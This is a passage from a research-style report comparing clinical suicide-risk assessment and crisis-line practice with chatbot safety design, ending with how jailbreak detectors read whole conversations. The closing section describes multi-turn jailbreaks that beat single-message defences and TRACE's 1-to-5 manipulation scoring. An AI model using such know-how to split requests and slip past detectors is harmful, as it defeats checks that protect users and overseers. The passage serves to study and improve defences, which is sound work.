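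Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) later questioned people more often. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, they followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 observations, some only ten minutes apart. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, and intent passed more quickly than desire. The estimates depended heavily on the gap between questions. The estimated duration of a severe state of suicidal desire was 9.5 hours when prompts were several hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they were ten minutes apart.

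A clinician who sees a patient once a week will miss most short suicidal episodes, but a whole episode could occur during one long conversation with a chatbot. Because risk can change this quickly, a calm conversation on Monday is weak evidence that the user is safe on Tuesday night, and a model has reason to ask again about suicidal thoughts if the user's tone changes.

*Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* raises the possibility that people whose suicidal thoughts vary more are at greater risk. *Multidimensional variability in ecological assessments predicts two clusters of suicidal patients* cites a study of 83 inpatients in which repeated daily ratings predicted suicide attempts after discharge very accurately. That result is promising, but the study is too small to establish whether greater variability means greater risk.

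### How poorly assessment predicts

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years. In a plain summary, Franklin and Ribeiro wrote that guessing would be right about 50% of the time and that no known factor does much better than 60%.

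Most of those studies tested one factor at a time, and the average study lasted nearly ten years. Kleiman and colleagues point out that less than 1% of the research looked at periods of a week or less. The result therefore counts against lists of risk factors, but short-term warning signs remain mostly untested.

Scales combine several factors into a score, but their high-risk classifications are still usually wrong. Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, pooled 70 studies of scales and biological tests. The positive predictive value, or precision, was 5.5% for suicide, meaning that 5.5% of the patients classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide. For self-harm, which is more common, it was 26.3%. Carter and colleagues concluded that no high-risk classification was clinically useful.

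The main obstacle is that suicide is rare, even among psychiatric patients. Carter and colleagues repeat an old calculation for a group in which 500 of every 100,000 patients die by suicide in a year. Even if a test had 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, far better than any real test, about two in three of the people it flagged would not die by suicide that year.

The C-SSRS screener has the same problem. Of the 18,684 patients in Stockholm, 13 died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year. The best threshold was a "yes" to question 3 or to a more serious question. Seven of the 13 patients who died in the first week met it, but so did about a quarter of all the others. The AUROC was 0.72 for the first week and 0.62 for the year. At every threshold, no more than 1.2% of the flagged patients died by suicide.

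A "no" to a question about suicidal thoughts is not very reassuring either. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) reports on 92,643 adults in general emergency care, 11 of whom died by suicide within a month. The screener identified two of the 11, a recall of 18%. Its recall for return visits for self-harm in the same period was higher, at 53%. Some of the patients who died may have hidden their suicidal thoughts, since stigma keeps many people from mentioning them. Others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later, which is plausible because these thoughts come and go quickly.

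Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of factors, and they cited early algorithms with about 90% accuracy. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has since reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the algorithms were no better than the older scales. Between 6% and 17% of the people the algorithms flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, depending on the outcome and the type of study.

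Spittal and colleagues also report likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here, it is how many times more often an algorithm flags people who later harm themselves or die than people who don't. The pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, while the ratio for the Stockholm threshold is about 2.3 for the first week. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence, but a flagged person's risk also depends on the base rate. In the general population, 0.1% of the people flagged would die by suicide within a year, compared with 17% among people who had just left hospital after self-harm.

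### Assessing in order to help

The current self-harm guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), NG225, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. Carter and colleagues quote an earlier NICE guideline that gave the same advice and shifted the emphasis from assessing risk to assessing needs.

American bodies are more favourable to screening, though they don't all agree. According to Spittal and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, doesn't recommend it for primary-care patients. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that screening every adult in emergency departments nearly doubled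 the detection of suicide risk. But finding out that someone has suicidal thoughts is much easier than predicting what they will do.

Fowler (2012) accepts that prediction is unlikely to succeed but still holds clinicians responsible for assessing risk and treating patients to reduce it. These positions are consistent if the purpose of assessment is to choose help. If the patient has a plan for suicide, the clinician can work out a safety plan with them. If they have access to lethal means, their family can help remove that access. If they are about to lose their home, a social worker may do more good than a psychiatrist. Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can change, and aftercare that has been shown to work, regardless of any risk score.

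Staff in Stockholm immediately admitted 28% of the patients who screened as low risk and only 51% of those who screened as high risk, so they did not simply follow the score. Some of the low-risk patients presumably needed admission for reasons other than suicide risk.

Bjureberg and colleagues would use the screener only for decisions in which false alarms are acceptable, such as whom to assess more fully or who might benefit from a follow-up call. They add that clinicians should never dismiss as low risk a patient who voices concern about suicide. The same limits seem right for a chatbot. A score is a good enough reason to ask a direct question or show a helpline banner, but a poor basis for calling the police or deciding that a user needs no more attention.

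### When a patient may be feigning

The closest equivalent in clinical practice to an attack on a chatbot is malingering, in which a patient invents or exaggerates symptoms for some gain, such as a bed for the night, food, medication or avoiding jail. In contingent or conditional suicidality, the patient ties a threat of suicide to a demand, usually for admission to hospital. *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain* (Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai, 2026) describes this as a common way to malinger.

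Psychiatrists often suspect that emergency patients are faking symptoms. In *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (Rumschik and Appel, 2018), psychiatrists completed a questionnaire after assessing each of 405 emergency patients. They suspected some degree of malingering in a third of the patients and strongly or definitely suspected it in 20%. Among the strongly suspected patients, the symptom they most often thought false was suicidal thinking (58%). The hospital admitted only 4% of this group. These figures measure suspicion, and Rumschik and Appel had no way to find out how many of the suspected patients were telling the truth.

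Clinicians look for several signs that a patient may be feigning symptoms. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) lists rare or contradictory symptoms, a readiness to agree to every symptom the interviewer suggests, and a mismatch between what patients report and how they behave. It describes a man who reported severe hallucinations but showed no visible distress, and whose records showed emergency visits almost every day. The Hospitalist's *I just saw Big Bird. He was 100 feet tall!* adds conditional threats. Long or repeated interviews can also help clinicians detect feigning, since it takes effort and the patient's story may start to change.

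There is little evidence that these signs work well. Zwick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which professional lie catchers, such as detectives and forensic psychologists, detected deception no better than other people. The best-regarded formal test has 172 questions, takes 30 to 40 minutes, and may still miss one malingerer in four. Nobody had formally studied such tests in emergency departments. The most detailed guidance concerns psychosis, where a clinician can compare a patient's account with typical hallucinations. A clinician has much less to check when a patient reports suicidal thoughts, because a person can have them and look calm.

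Lambert followed some of these patients for seven years. In 1,381 psychiatric triage assessments at a US veterans' hospital, 137 patients had presented as acutely suicidal. Lambert classed 45 of them as contingently suicidal because they had either tied a threat to the decision on admission or later admitted to exaggerating. The other 92 were classed as noncontingent.

| Outcome after seven years | Contingent (45 patients) | Noncontingent (92 patients) |
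|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed or strongly suspected suicide | 0 | 10 |
| At least one serious suicide attempt | 4 | 17 |
| Death from any cause | 2 | 18 |

The contingent group did better, so the distinction seems somewhat informative. But four of the 45, or about 9%, made an attempt serious enough to need hospital treatment. The absence of suicides is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a group of 45 would have about a one in ten chance of having none even if the true rate over seven years were 5%. Lambert warns that the patients were mostly middle-aged men, and that the contingent group, many of whom were homeless, may have been harder to trace.

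A larger follow-up, of 4,710 visits to a psychiatric emergency service, gave similar results. None of the 236 patients diagnosed with malingering died by suicide within a year, but even at the other patients' rate, fewer than one death would be expected in a group that size. The malingering group had about two and a half times the other patients' odds of returning to an emergency department after self-harm.

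Disbelieving a patient is dangerous partly because someone can be exaggerating and ill at once. Bellman, Chinthalapally and colleagues (2022), in *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings*, note that malingering and verified mental illness commonly coexist. A refusal can also push someone to prove they are at risk. *Suicidal and asking for money for food* (2016) describes a 59-year-old man who came to an emergency room after a suicide attempt and was not admitted. A few days later, he made a far more dangerous attempt to make sure he would be admitted. His doctors concluded that he mainly wanted reliable food and housing, and his suicidal thoughts subsided when his siblings offered to help with both. The same article cites research in which clinicians suspected malingering in patients who were not feigning.

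The practical advice is therefore to respond to the danger before investigating the motive. Madan, Graypel and Felthous (2021), in *Two Cases of Feigned Homicidality*, recommend taking any threat against other people seriously and assessing the risk before considering whether the patient is feigning. Zwick and colleagues tell clinicians not to accuse a patient of lying, and to ask what else might be wrong so that the patient can reveal the real need. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this advice, though it seems sensible.

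A chatbot has less reason than a hospital to disbelieve a user, because a hospital that believes a false story may give away a bed that another patient needs. When a user threatens self-harm unless the model complies, the four serious attempts in Lambert's contingent group are a good reason to treat the threat as possible danger, though not to comply.

The signs clinicians use to detect feigning would not reveal an attacker who never claims to be in distress. Malingering patients draw attention to a danger they have invented or exaggerated, whereas many attackers try to look harmless.

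### What a model has to work with

An emergency assessment draws on much more than the patient's words. Psychiatric Times lists separate interviews with a triage nurse and a psychiatrist, observation in the waiting room, telephone calls, past records and conversations with security staff. A model that works from text alone can't hear a flat or slurred voice or examine the user for injury or intoxication, and it usually can't phone a relative to check a story. Crisis-line workers share some of these limits, though they can hear the caller on the phone, and they have developed their own ways of questioning callers they can't verify.

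Most models also lack the user's history. Saltz and Leibowicz note that few AI systems have information about past attempts, and that US privacy law makes it difficult to ask for medical history safely. Notes carried between conversations, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, fill a small part of this gap. Follow-up is even harder. Almost half of the Stockholm patients visited an outpatient clinic within a week of being screened, whereas a chatbot has to wait for the user to come back, and it gets no information about why a user doesn't.

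A clinician works from memory and from notes that compress an hour into a paragraph, while a model has the user's exact words in order and can compare the third message with the thirtieth. This helps with the part of an assessment that concerns recent change. The transcript may show that a user has moved from writing about a character to writing "I", or from wishing to be dead to intending to act. The user may also be talking to the model during the one to three hours when suicidal thinking peaks, while the next appointment is days away.

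A change in what a user writes does not directly measure a change in the person. Kleiman's participants answered the same questions each time, whereas chatbot users write whatever they like, partly in reaction to the model's replies. Conversations labelled by clinicians can show how well a model's reading matches an expert's, but the expert is working from the same text. A model can partly address this by asking directly about suicidal thoughts and intent, and asking again later in similar words. It can then compare the two answers instead of inferring a change from the user's tone.

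## What crisis lines do with callers they cannot verify

People who answer crisis lines usually have only a voice or a few lines of text to go on, with no medical records and no relatives to ask. Some callers are playing a joke, some want sexual gratification, and a small number of people make a large share of the calls. Three services publish enough of their rules to show how they handle such callers. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 US centers that people reach by calling or texting 988. Samaritans is a charity in the UK and Ireland, and Crisis Text Line is a US service whose volunteers answer by text.

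### From the first question to the last resort

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets the rules for every center in the network. Counsellors first have to build a connection, since a caller who doesn't trust them has little reason to answer honestly. They must then ask every contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words if they get the same information.

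The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. Asking early is meant to catch an attempt already in progress. The question includes the phrase "past few days" because some people who aren't ready to admit that they are suicidal now will talk about how they felt a few days ago, and that can lead to the present.

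If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must complete a safety assessment covering desire (the wish to die), intent, capability (whether the caller could act on that wish) and buffers (whatever holds them back, such as a reason to live). Joiner et al. (2007) set out the research behind an earlier version of these standards. The content overlaps heavily with the C-SSRS, but 988's guide puts more weight on the flow of the conversation. Counsellors listen to the caller's account and ask only about what is missing, instead of reading out a form.

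The counsellor should use the assessment to determine whether the risk is imminent, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts. A caller may meet this definition if they say they want and intend to die and they are able to act on this. Crisis Text Line instead asks in turn whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to means, and a time frame of 24 to 48 hours (Crisis Text Line, 2020).

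Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, looked for what distinguished the crisis counselling conversations that ended with a call to emergency services. In these conversations, texters more often mentioned lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety, and they wrote more than their counsellors did. Staff decided when to call, so the list partly describes what worries counsellors. The finding about who wrote more is still a useful warning for chatbots, which tend to write far more than the user.

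Most contacts don't reach that point, and the counsellor and caller make a safety plan together. A full plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends or family to contact, professionals to contact, and how to make the surroundings safer. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that two-thirds of callers worked on a plan for future suicidal thoughts or actions. Those who did were more likely to say that the call had helped and had kept them from acting. This may be partly because people who are already calming down find it easier to plan.

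If a caller at imminent risk can't or won't take any step towards safety, or an attempt is already under way, 988 requires the counsellor to request emergency services, even without the caller's consent. Counsellors may do this only after less invasive options have failed. Supervisors must be available at all hours to advise, and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, to consider whether a gentler approach could have worked. The center must also try to confirm that the responders reached the person.

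At Crisis Text Line, supervisors decide whether to send emergency responders while the volunteer keeps texting. The service gives incompatible figures for how often it sends them. It reports rescues in 0.82% of conversations, but also says that fewer than 1% of conversations reach imminent risk and only 40% of those end in a rescue, which would put the rate below 0.4%. Either way, it resolves nearly all conversations without a rescue.

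Critics want involuntary interventions to stop altogether. *The Problem With 988* (2024), by the peer-support hotline Trans Lifeline, argues that 988 has built non-consensual intervention into its system, and calls for crisis care based on consent. People who expect a police visit may hide the thoughts the counsellor is asking about. But a ban on all involuntary help would also rule out helping a caller who has lost consciousness. 988's compromise seems reasonable, although it depends on how strictly each center interprets "last resort".

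### Letting a machine sort the queue

Crisis Text Line uses automation before any human reads a message. Its *Privacy Policy* says software may help decide who reaches a volunteer first, based on urgency. The sorting began with a list of 50 words that staff thought would indicate danger. According to the organization's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list worked poorly because it sent someone who wrote that they were not suicidal, just depressed, to the top of the queue, but not someone who described an attempt in words that weren't on the list.

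The next version learned from conversations that counsellors had marked as high-risk in a survey afterwards. It used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a phrase and an outcome occur together than they would by chance. Suppose 2% of all conversations are high-risk, but 10% of those containing a certain phrase are. The ratio is five, and its logarithm is the phrase's score. On more than 45,000 new conversations, this model had 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list.

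Crisis Text Line also reported an accuracy of 90.2%, which is harder to interpret because a model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate if one conversation in 20 were high-risk. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, written around the end of 2017, is more informative. It reports that a later neural-network version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, which means it missed about one in seven. The post gives no false positive rate. The model read only the opening messages, so it couldn't detect someone getting worse during the conversation. These results come from old technology, and current models can probably do better.

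The service's use of the score has held up better. A false alarm moves someone up the queue and makes others wait slightly longer, while a miss leaves someone in the ordinary queue, where a volunteer will still ask about suicide. Nobody loses access because of the score. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* describes another triage model, CMD-1, which cut response times from over ten hours to ten minutes. One of the people who worked on it argues that the clinical teams using such a model should choose its threshold, rather than its developers. This makes sense because the right threshold depends on how many extra cases the staff can handle.

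### Hoaxes, abuse and sexual calls

988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020, updated February 2024) tells counsellors to treat all contacts as appropriate until shown otherwise. Shouting and swearing don't prove that a contact is inappropriate, because many people in crisis are angry. Counsellors should let the person speak and avoid orders such as "calm down", since the hostility may fade once someone is listening.

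If the abuse continues, the counsellor asks directly whether there is an emergency, whether the caller is thinking of suicide or has done anything to harm themselves, and whether they are thinking of harming anyone else. The counsellor then lists what the line can offer, such as referrals or a visit from a mobile crisis team. If the caller declines all of these and the abuse goes on, the counsellor warns them that the conversation will end, explains why, and ends it.

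Centers can log repeated abuse and circulate a short description of the caller so staff respond consistently. They can't block or ban anyone from 988. As a last resort, a center may send an abusive caller to a recorded message that gives the emergency number, but only after establishing that the caller is not at risk and working with the national organization on alternatives.

For less obvious pranks, the guidance suggests gently pointing out what doesn't make sense. If the caller's explanation doesn't make sense either, the counsellor says so and offers to talk about what really prompted the call. Counsellors invite even a giggling teenager to come back, since "a prank contact today might be tomorrow's crisis contact". With sexual calls, counsellors keep their replies short and neutral, name the behaviour when it occurs, and end the call firmly if it continues.

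Samaritans is much stricter. Its *Feedback on historic service* states that volunteers quickly end calls from people seeking sexual gratification, often at once. In the 1970s and 80s, some female volunteers staffed a separate service for such callers, known as the "Brenda line", because the founder believed that these callers still deserved time. Samaritans closed it in 1987 and now says that it should never have existed. According to Samaritans' *I have been restricted from calling*, the charity restricts a number for 90 days after repeated threatening, sexually abusive or personally abusive calls, and for 12 months after further reports.

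Callers can exploit the rule that counsellors must check for suicide risk. *Crisis hotlines are being targeted for sexually harassing phone calls* (KRPS, 2024) includes former counsellor Lily Lantz's account of men who said they were suicidal so that she had to stay on the line while they masturbated. She couldn't tell whether they were suicidal. Her center had a list that sent abusive numbers to voicemail for 24 hours, but counsellors still had to check each caller for risk first. Connecticut Public (2024), which carried the same report, adds that six former counsellors were suing a Colorado center, saying they couldn't hang up on abusive callers without permission, which the center denied.

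Presuming good faith is therefore hard on staff in these cases. A chatbot developer can be more patient than a crisis center because a long abusive conversation with a chatbot doesn't exhaust a volunteer or keep another caller waiting. Some limit may still be reasonable, like the one in Anthropic's rule on ending conversations.

The nearest thing to an attack on a crisis line is swatting, in which someone falsely reports an emergency so that armed police turn up at another person's address. The caller wants the center to act, just as an attacker wants a chatbot to produce a particular output. Under 988's guidance, counsellors treat a third party's report as real while watching for signs of a hoax. They try to get the caller to ring 911 directly or join a conference call. If the caller refuses, they consider whether the reasons make sense and consult a supervisor. 988 also tells counsellors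 to try to reach the person said to be in danger, even when the report is genuine. The center can thus take the report seriously without immediately doing what the caller wants, much as a model does when it withholds dangerous detail and keeps talking.

### People who call again and again

A chatbot user who keeps returning with the same request can look like an attacker trying different wordings. Crisis lines also get repeated calls from people with no such intent. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026) cites an Australian study in which frequent callers accounted for 60.1% of all calls. There is no agreed definition of a frequent caller, though some researchers use 20 or more calls a month. Interviews with frequent callers have found that some call in response to a particular upset, some for support they can't get elsewhere, and some out of habit.

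Frequent callers are more likely to be suicidal than other callers. LifeLine International therefore tells services to check these callers' safety, never to regard them as time wasters, and to keep the policy on frequent callers separate from the one on abusive callers. It considers refusing service as a punishment ineffective and possibly harmful. In one model from Australian research, each frequent caller has a dedicated, specially trained worker and set calling times.

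The 988 Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020) requires counsellors to ask about suicide on every contact, even if the person has always said no. Centers may limit the length or frequency of calls, but they should set the limits with the caller where possible, and the limits should benefit the caller as well as the center. For example, a caller who isn't suicidal might agree to spend 30 minutes on a coping plan before calling again.

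Samaritans can restrict callers who reach 20 hours of conversation or 100 calls within 30 days. Its *Privacy Statement* confirms that software monitors the volume of contacts and triggers some restrictions automatically. Volunteers don't see callers' phone numbers, but central systems store them in masked form, along with the times of calls and the concerns discussed. A restricted caller can ask a support officer to ring back, and the two may agree on a plan that lets the caller keep talking to volunteers. If the caller and officer never speak, or the officer thinks the restriction should stay, it lasts 30 days.

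This goes further than 988 allows, and a person who is getting worse could easily reach 100 calls in a month. The argument for the limit is that volunteers have only so many hours and other callers can't get through. Nightline Association's *Misuse of Service Policy*, for student listening services, also permits nightly time limits, but it forbids volunteers to end a call once the caller mentions suicide. Frequent callers may need to chat for a while before raising a heavy subject, so some could reach the time limit before they mention suicide.

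An AI company has less need to ration conversations in this way, but it could still follow LifeLine International in judging the behaviour and not the person. Repetition alone is weak evidence of an attack, and among people who talk about suicide it may be a reason for more concern.

### What good helpers did

Crisis lines have often fallen short of these rules. A team led by Brian Mishara silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US centers and compared them with models of good practice. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) concluded that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk and that quality varied greatly between centers. Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007), a blog post quoting a press summary, reports that in 723 of 1,431 calls the helper never asked whether the caller was suicidal. It also reports 33 apparent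 suicide attempts in progress during calls but only six rescue efforts, partly because some callers broke off contact.

The team also found that better results in the 1,431 crisis calls were associated with empathy and respect, a supportive approach with good contact, and solving problems together with the caller, but not with active listening. That is a little surprising, since reflecting back what someone has said is a staple of helpline training. Chatbots also do this fluently. The study was observational, so some callers may have been easier both to get on with and to help. Still, the results suggest that a model should do more than paraphrase the user's feelings, for example by working out with them what to do in the next few hours.

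Later research supports this. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of about two weeks after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call helped, and 88.1% said it stopped them from killing themselves. Callers who rated the counsellor highly for connection, joint problem-solving and attention to safety were much more likely to report these benefits.

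The percentages are probably too favourable. Counsellors didn't invite callers who needed emergency services, and 23% of those invited declined to be contacted. Callers also judged their own outcomes, and there was no comparison group. In an older study that Gould and colleagues cite, hopelessness kept falling in the weeks after the call, but 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) examined callers whom counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk. The more engaged a caller was, the more likely the counsellor was to reduce the danger without sending emergency services.

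Centers also differ in whom they serve. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* found that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% across ten centers, and that compliance with the rules on asking about suicide varied widely. A center that asks fewer callers will identify fewer who are at risk, so differences in how often centers ask may explain some of the range.

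### A sequence of questions for a model

The table adapts these practices for chatbot conversations that have turned dark. It is an inference from crisis-line policy, not an established protocol. The wording is illustrative. A model should ask one question at a time and skip any the user has already answered.

| Question | Answers that raise concern | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Have you done anything to hurt yourself today? | "Yes" suggests an emergency: urge the user to contact emergency services and keep talking | "No" allows time for the next question |
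| Have you had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today? | "Yes" suggests real risk, even if the rest looks staged | "No" is mildly reassuring; ask again if the tone changes |
| Do you intend to act on them, and how soon? | Intention and a short time frame suggest imminent risk, especially if the user has access to means | Thoughts without intention suggest there is time to make a plan |
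| What, or who, could help you stay safe tonight? | "Nothing" or "nobody" suggests pressing harder for human help | A named friend or activity gives the plan a starting point |
| What would help most right now? | Company or relief suggests deterioration; insistence on the withheld detail suggests an attack or a person set on dying | A scene that works without the detail suggests a writer |
| Something here doesn't fit. Can you help me understand it? | A new disclosure may reveal the real need | A story that keeps changing suggests a pretext, but doesn't rule out distress |

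The first four questions measure danger but do little to expose an attacker, who can answer "yes" to all of them but gains nothing by doing so. The fifth is more useful for telling users apart because it offers them something other than the detail. A person in despair may accept the offer, and so may a novelist, but an attacker has little use for it. The sixth comes from 988's advice on pranks. A model should use it sparingly, because people in crisis often tell their stories out of order and a suspicious tone could end the conversation.

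In the invented conversation about the man who has stopped answering his phone, the user mentions barely sleeping in the fourth message. Under 988's timing, a counsellor would have asked about suicide by about then, before the user asks for detail in the sixth. A model could say that it's glad to continue the story, and ask whether any of it is about the user as well. A "no" would change little, but "sometimes" would give the model information it couldn't get from rereading the messages.

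The comparison between crisis lines and chatbots is limited. Crisis lines hold no dangerous information for a caller to extract, so a counsellor who believes a false story loses mostly time, except in cases such as swatting, where a false report sends armed police to someone's home. A chatbot can assume, as counsellors do, that distress is genuine, but it can't assume that the request is harmless. People who contact 988 have chosen a suicide prevention service, so its counsellors can ask all of them about suicide. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet would find the question bizarre, so a chatbot needs some sign of distress before asking it.

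### Help and enforcement outside the chat

A crisis counsellor can bring in a supervisor, a mobile team or an ambulance. AI companies have begun to build rough equivalents. The helpline banner on Claude.ai is the least intrusive, since no other person learns of the conversation. A trusted contact is someone the user names in advance and the company can alert in a severe case. This comes closest to the friends and family listed in a safety plan. OpenAI began exploring the idea in 2025 and has since introduced it as an option for adults. It involves another person with the user's consent, but it can't help someone who has nobody to name.

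Human review is harder to provide. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot connected to a team of clinicians. In the first phase, 624 adults answered a questionnaire, and 81 reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Clinicians began trying to contact them after an average of 11 minutes but reached only 25, or 31%.

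In the second phase, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and alerted the team to signs of suicidal thinking or imminent harm. The model could consider earlier conversations but had to find evidence in the current one, and a clinician made the assessment. The questionnaire and the conversations together triggered alerts for 172 of 650 participants. The team began texting as well as calling, and reached 73 of those 172 people (42.4%).

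All the participants had consented and knew a clinician might phone them. A general-purpose chatbot often has no phone number to call. Reading the transcript afterwards also means the person may have closed the app before the alert goes out. A live crisis counsellor doesn't have this problem, which is one more reason for a model to keep a user in crisis talking.

The number of cases is another obstacle to human review. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. Companies will have to reserve human review for a small fraction of cases and rely largely on the classifier to select them.

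Notifying the police can do the most damage if the company is wrong. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it routed conversations about harming other people to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It later said that for teenagers it would try to reach the parents, and might contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

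988 will send emergency services without consent to an adult at imminent risk of suicide, but only after its counsellors have talked to the person and tried to agree on something less drastic. A reviewer who reads a transcript hours later has done neither, so OpenAI's caution about self-harm cases seems defensible, provided that the model itself keeps urging the person towards human help.

### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

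Threats to other people present a harder choice, and one case has dominated the debate about it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died by suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't report it because it decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

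OpenAI defended a high threshold, arguing that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families, and that frequent referrals would intrude on privacy. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, the company loosened its criteria and acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new ones. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

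The case doesn't show where the threshold should be, because the public doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged whose owners never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, reporting them all would have sent police to many harmless users. The case does show that "imminent" is a hard test for a company that sees only text. 988's definition of imminent risk works partly because a counsellor can ask the caller what they intend to do and when. OpenAI's reviewers apparently had to judge imminence without those answers.

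Banning a user makes sense when the user is extracting harmful content, although a determined one can open another account. A ban is a weak safety measure when a user may be close to violence, because it ends the conversation in which somebody might have noticed a change and alerts nobody who could help. A company that bans such a user should at least decide separately whether anyone else needs to know. For users who are a danger only to themselves, 988's policy of not letting centers ban anyone is a better model.

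### What the law requires

Governments have started to write parts of crisis practice into law. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, broadly those that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have a published protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

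From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services.

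These laws set a minimum standard that some companion apps might not otherwise have met, and the published protocols should make the apps easier to compare. But the laws focus on referral, which is only one step in a crisis contact. SB 243 doesn't require a chatbot to ask about suicide, make a safety plan or stay in the conversation. An operator could probably comply with a flat refusal and a phone number, which one professional in Tang's study compared to hanging up. The annual count is also hard to interpret, since a high number could mean careful detection or a banner that appears whenever someone writes about death.

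## How attack detectors read a conversation, and why distress can trigger them

A crisis counsellor treats a caller as genuine unless there is good reason not to. Designers build attack detectors to protect the model from the user, so they start from the concern that the user may be an attacker. These approaches conflict when someone in distress writes to a chatbot that has such a detector.

Detectors have begun to read whole conversations because attackers spread their requests over many messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites human testers whose multi-turn attacks succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that stopped more than 90% of single-message attacks. Reading the history can also reduce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a detector that scores each user message alone with one that also sees the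 user's earlier messages. Both flag a conversation if any message crosses the threshold. With the history, the false positive rate fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

A rate of 22% is still far too high for a product. Part of the problem is that a detector that checks every message can make a mistake on each one. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% per message and the errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would have about an 18% chance of setting off at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but people who confide in a chatbot for hours are still more likely to set off a false alarm than people who ask it one question.

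### TRACE: two readings before each reply

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write a hidden assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model first lists any of 11 manipulation cues it finds and the turns where they occur. It then writes the strongest case for a benign reading and for an adversarial one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a score from 1 to 5, which determines how it responds.

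| Score | Conversation so far | Action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Allow: answer in full |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Allow: answer in full |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but the latest message has a safe answer | Caution: stay general |
| 4 | A disguised request whose natural answer would be harmful | Decline |
| 5 | An openly harmful request | Decline |

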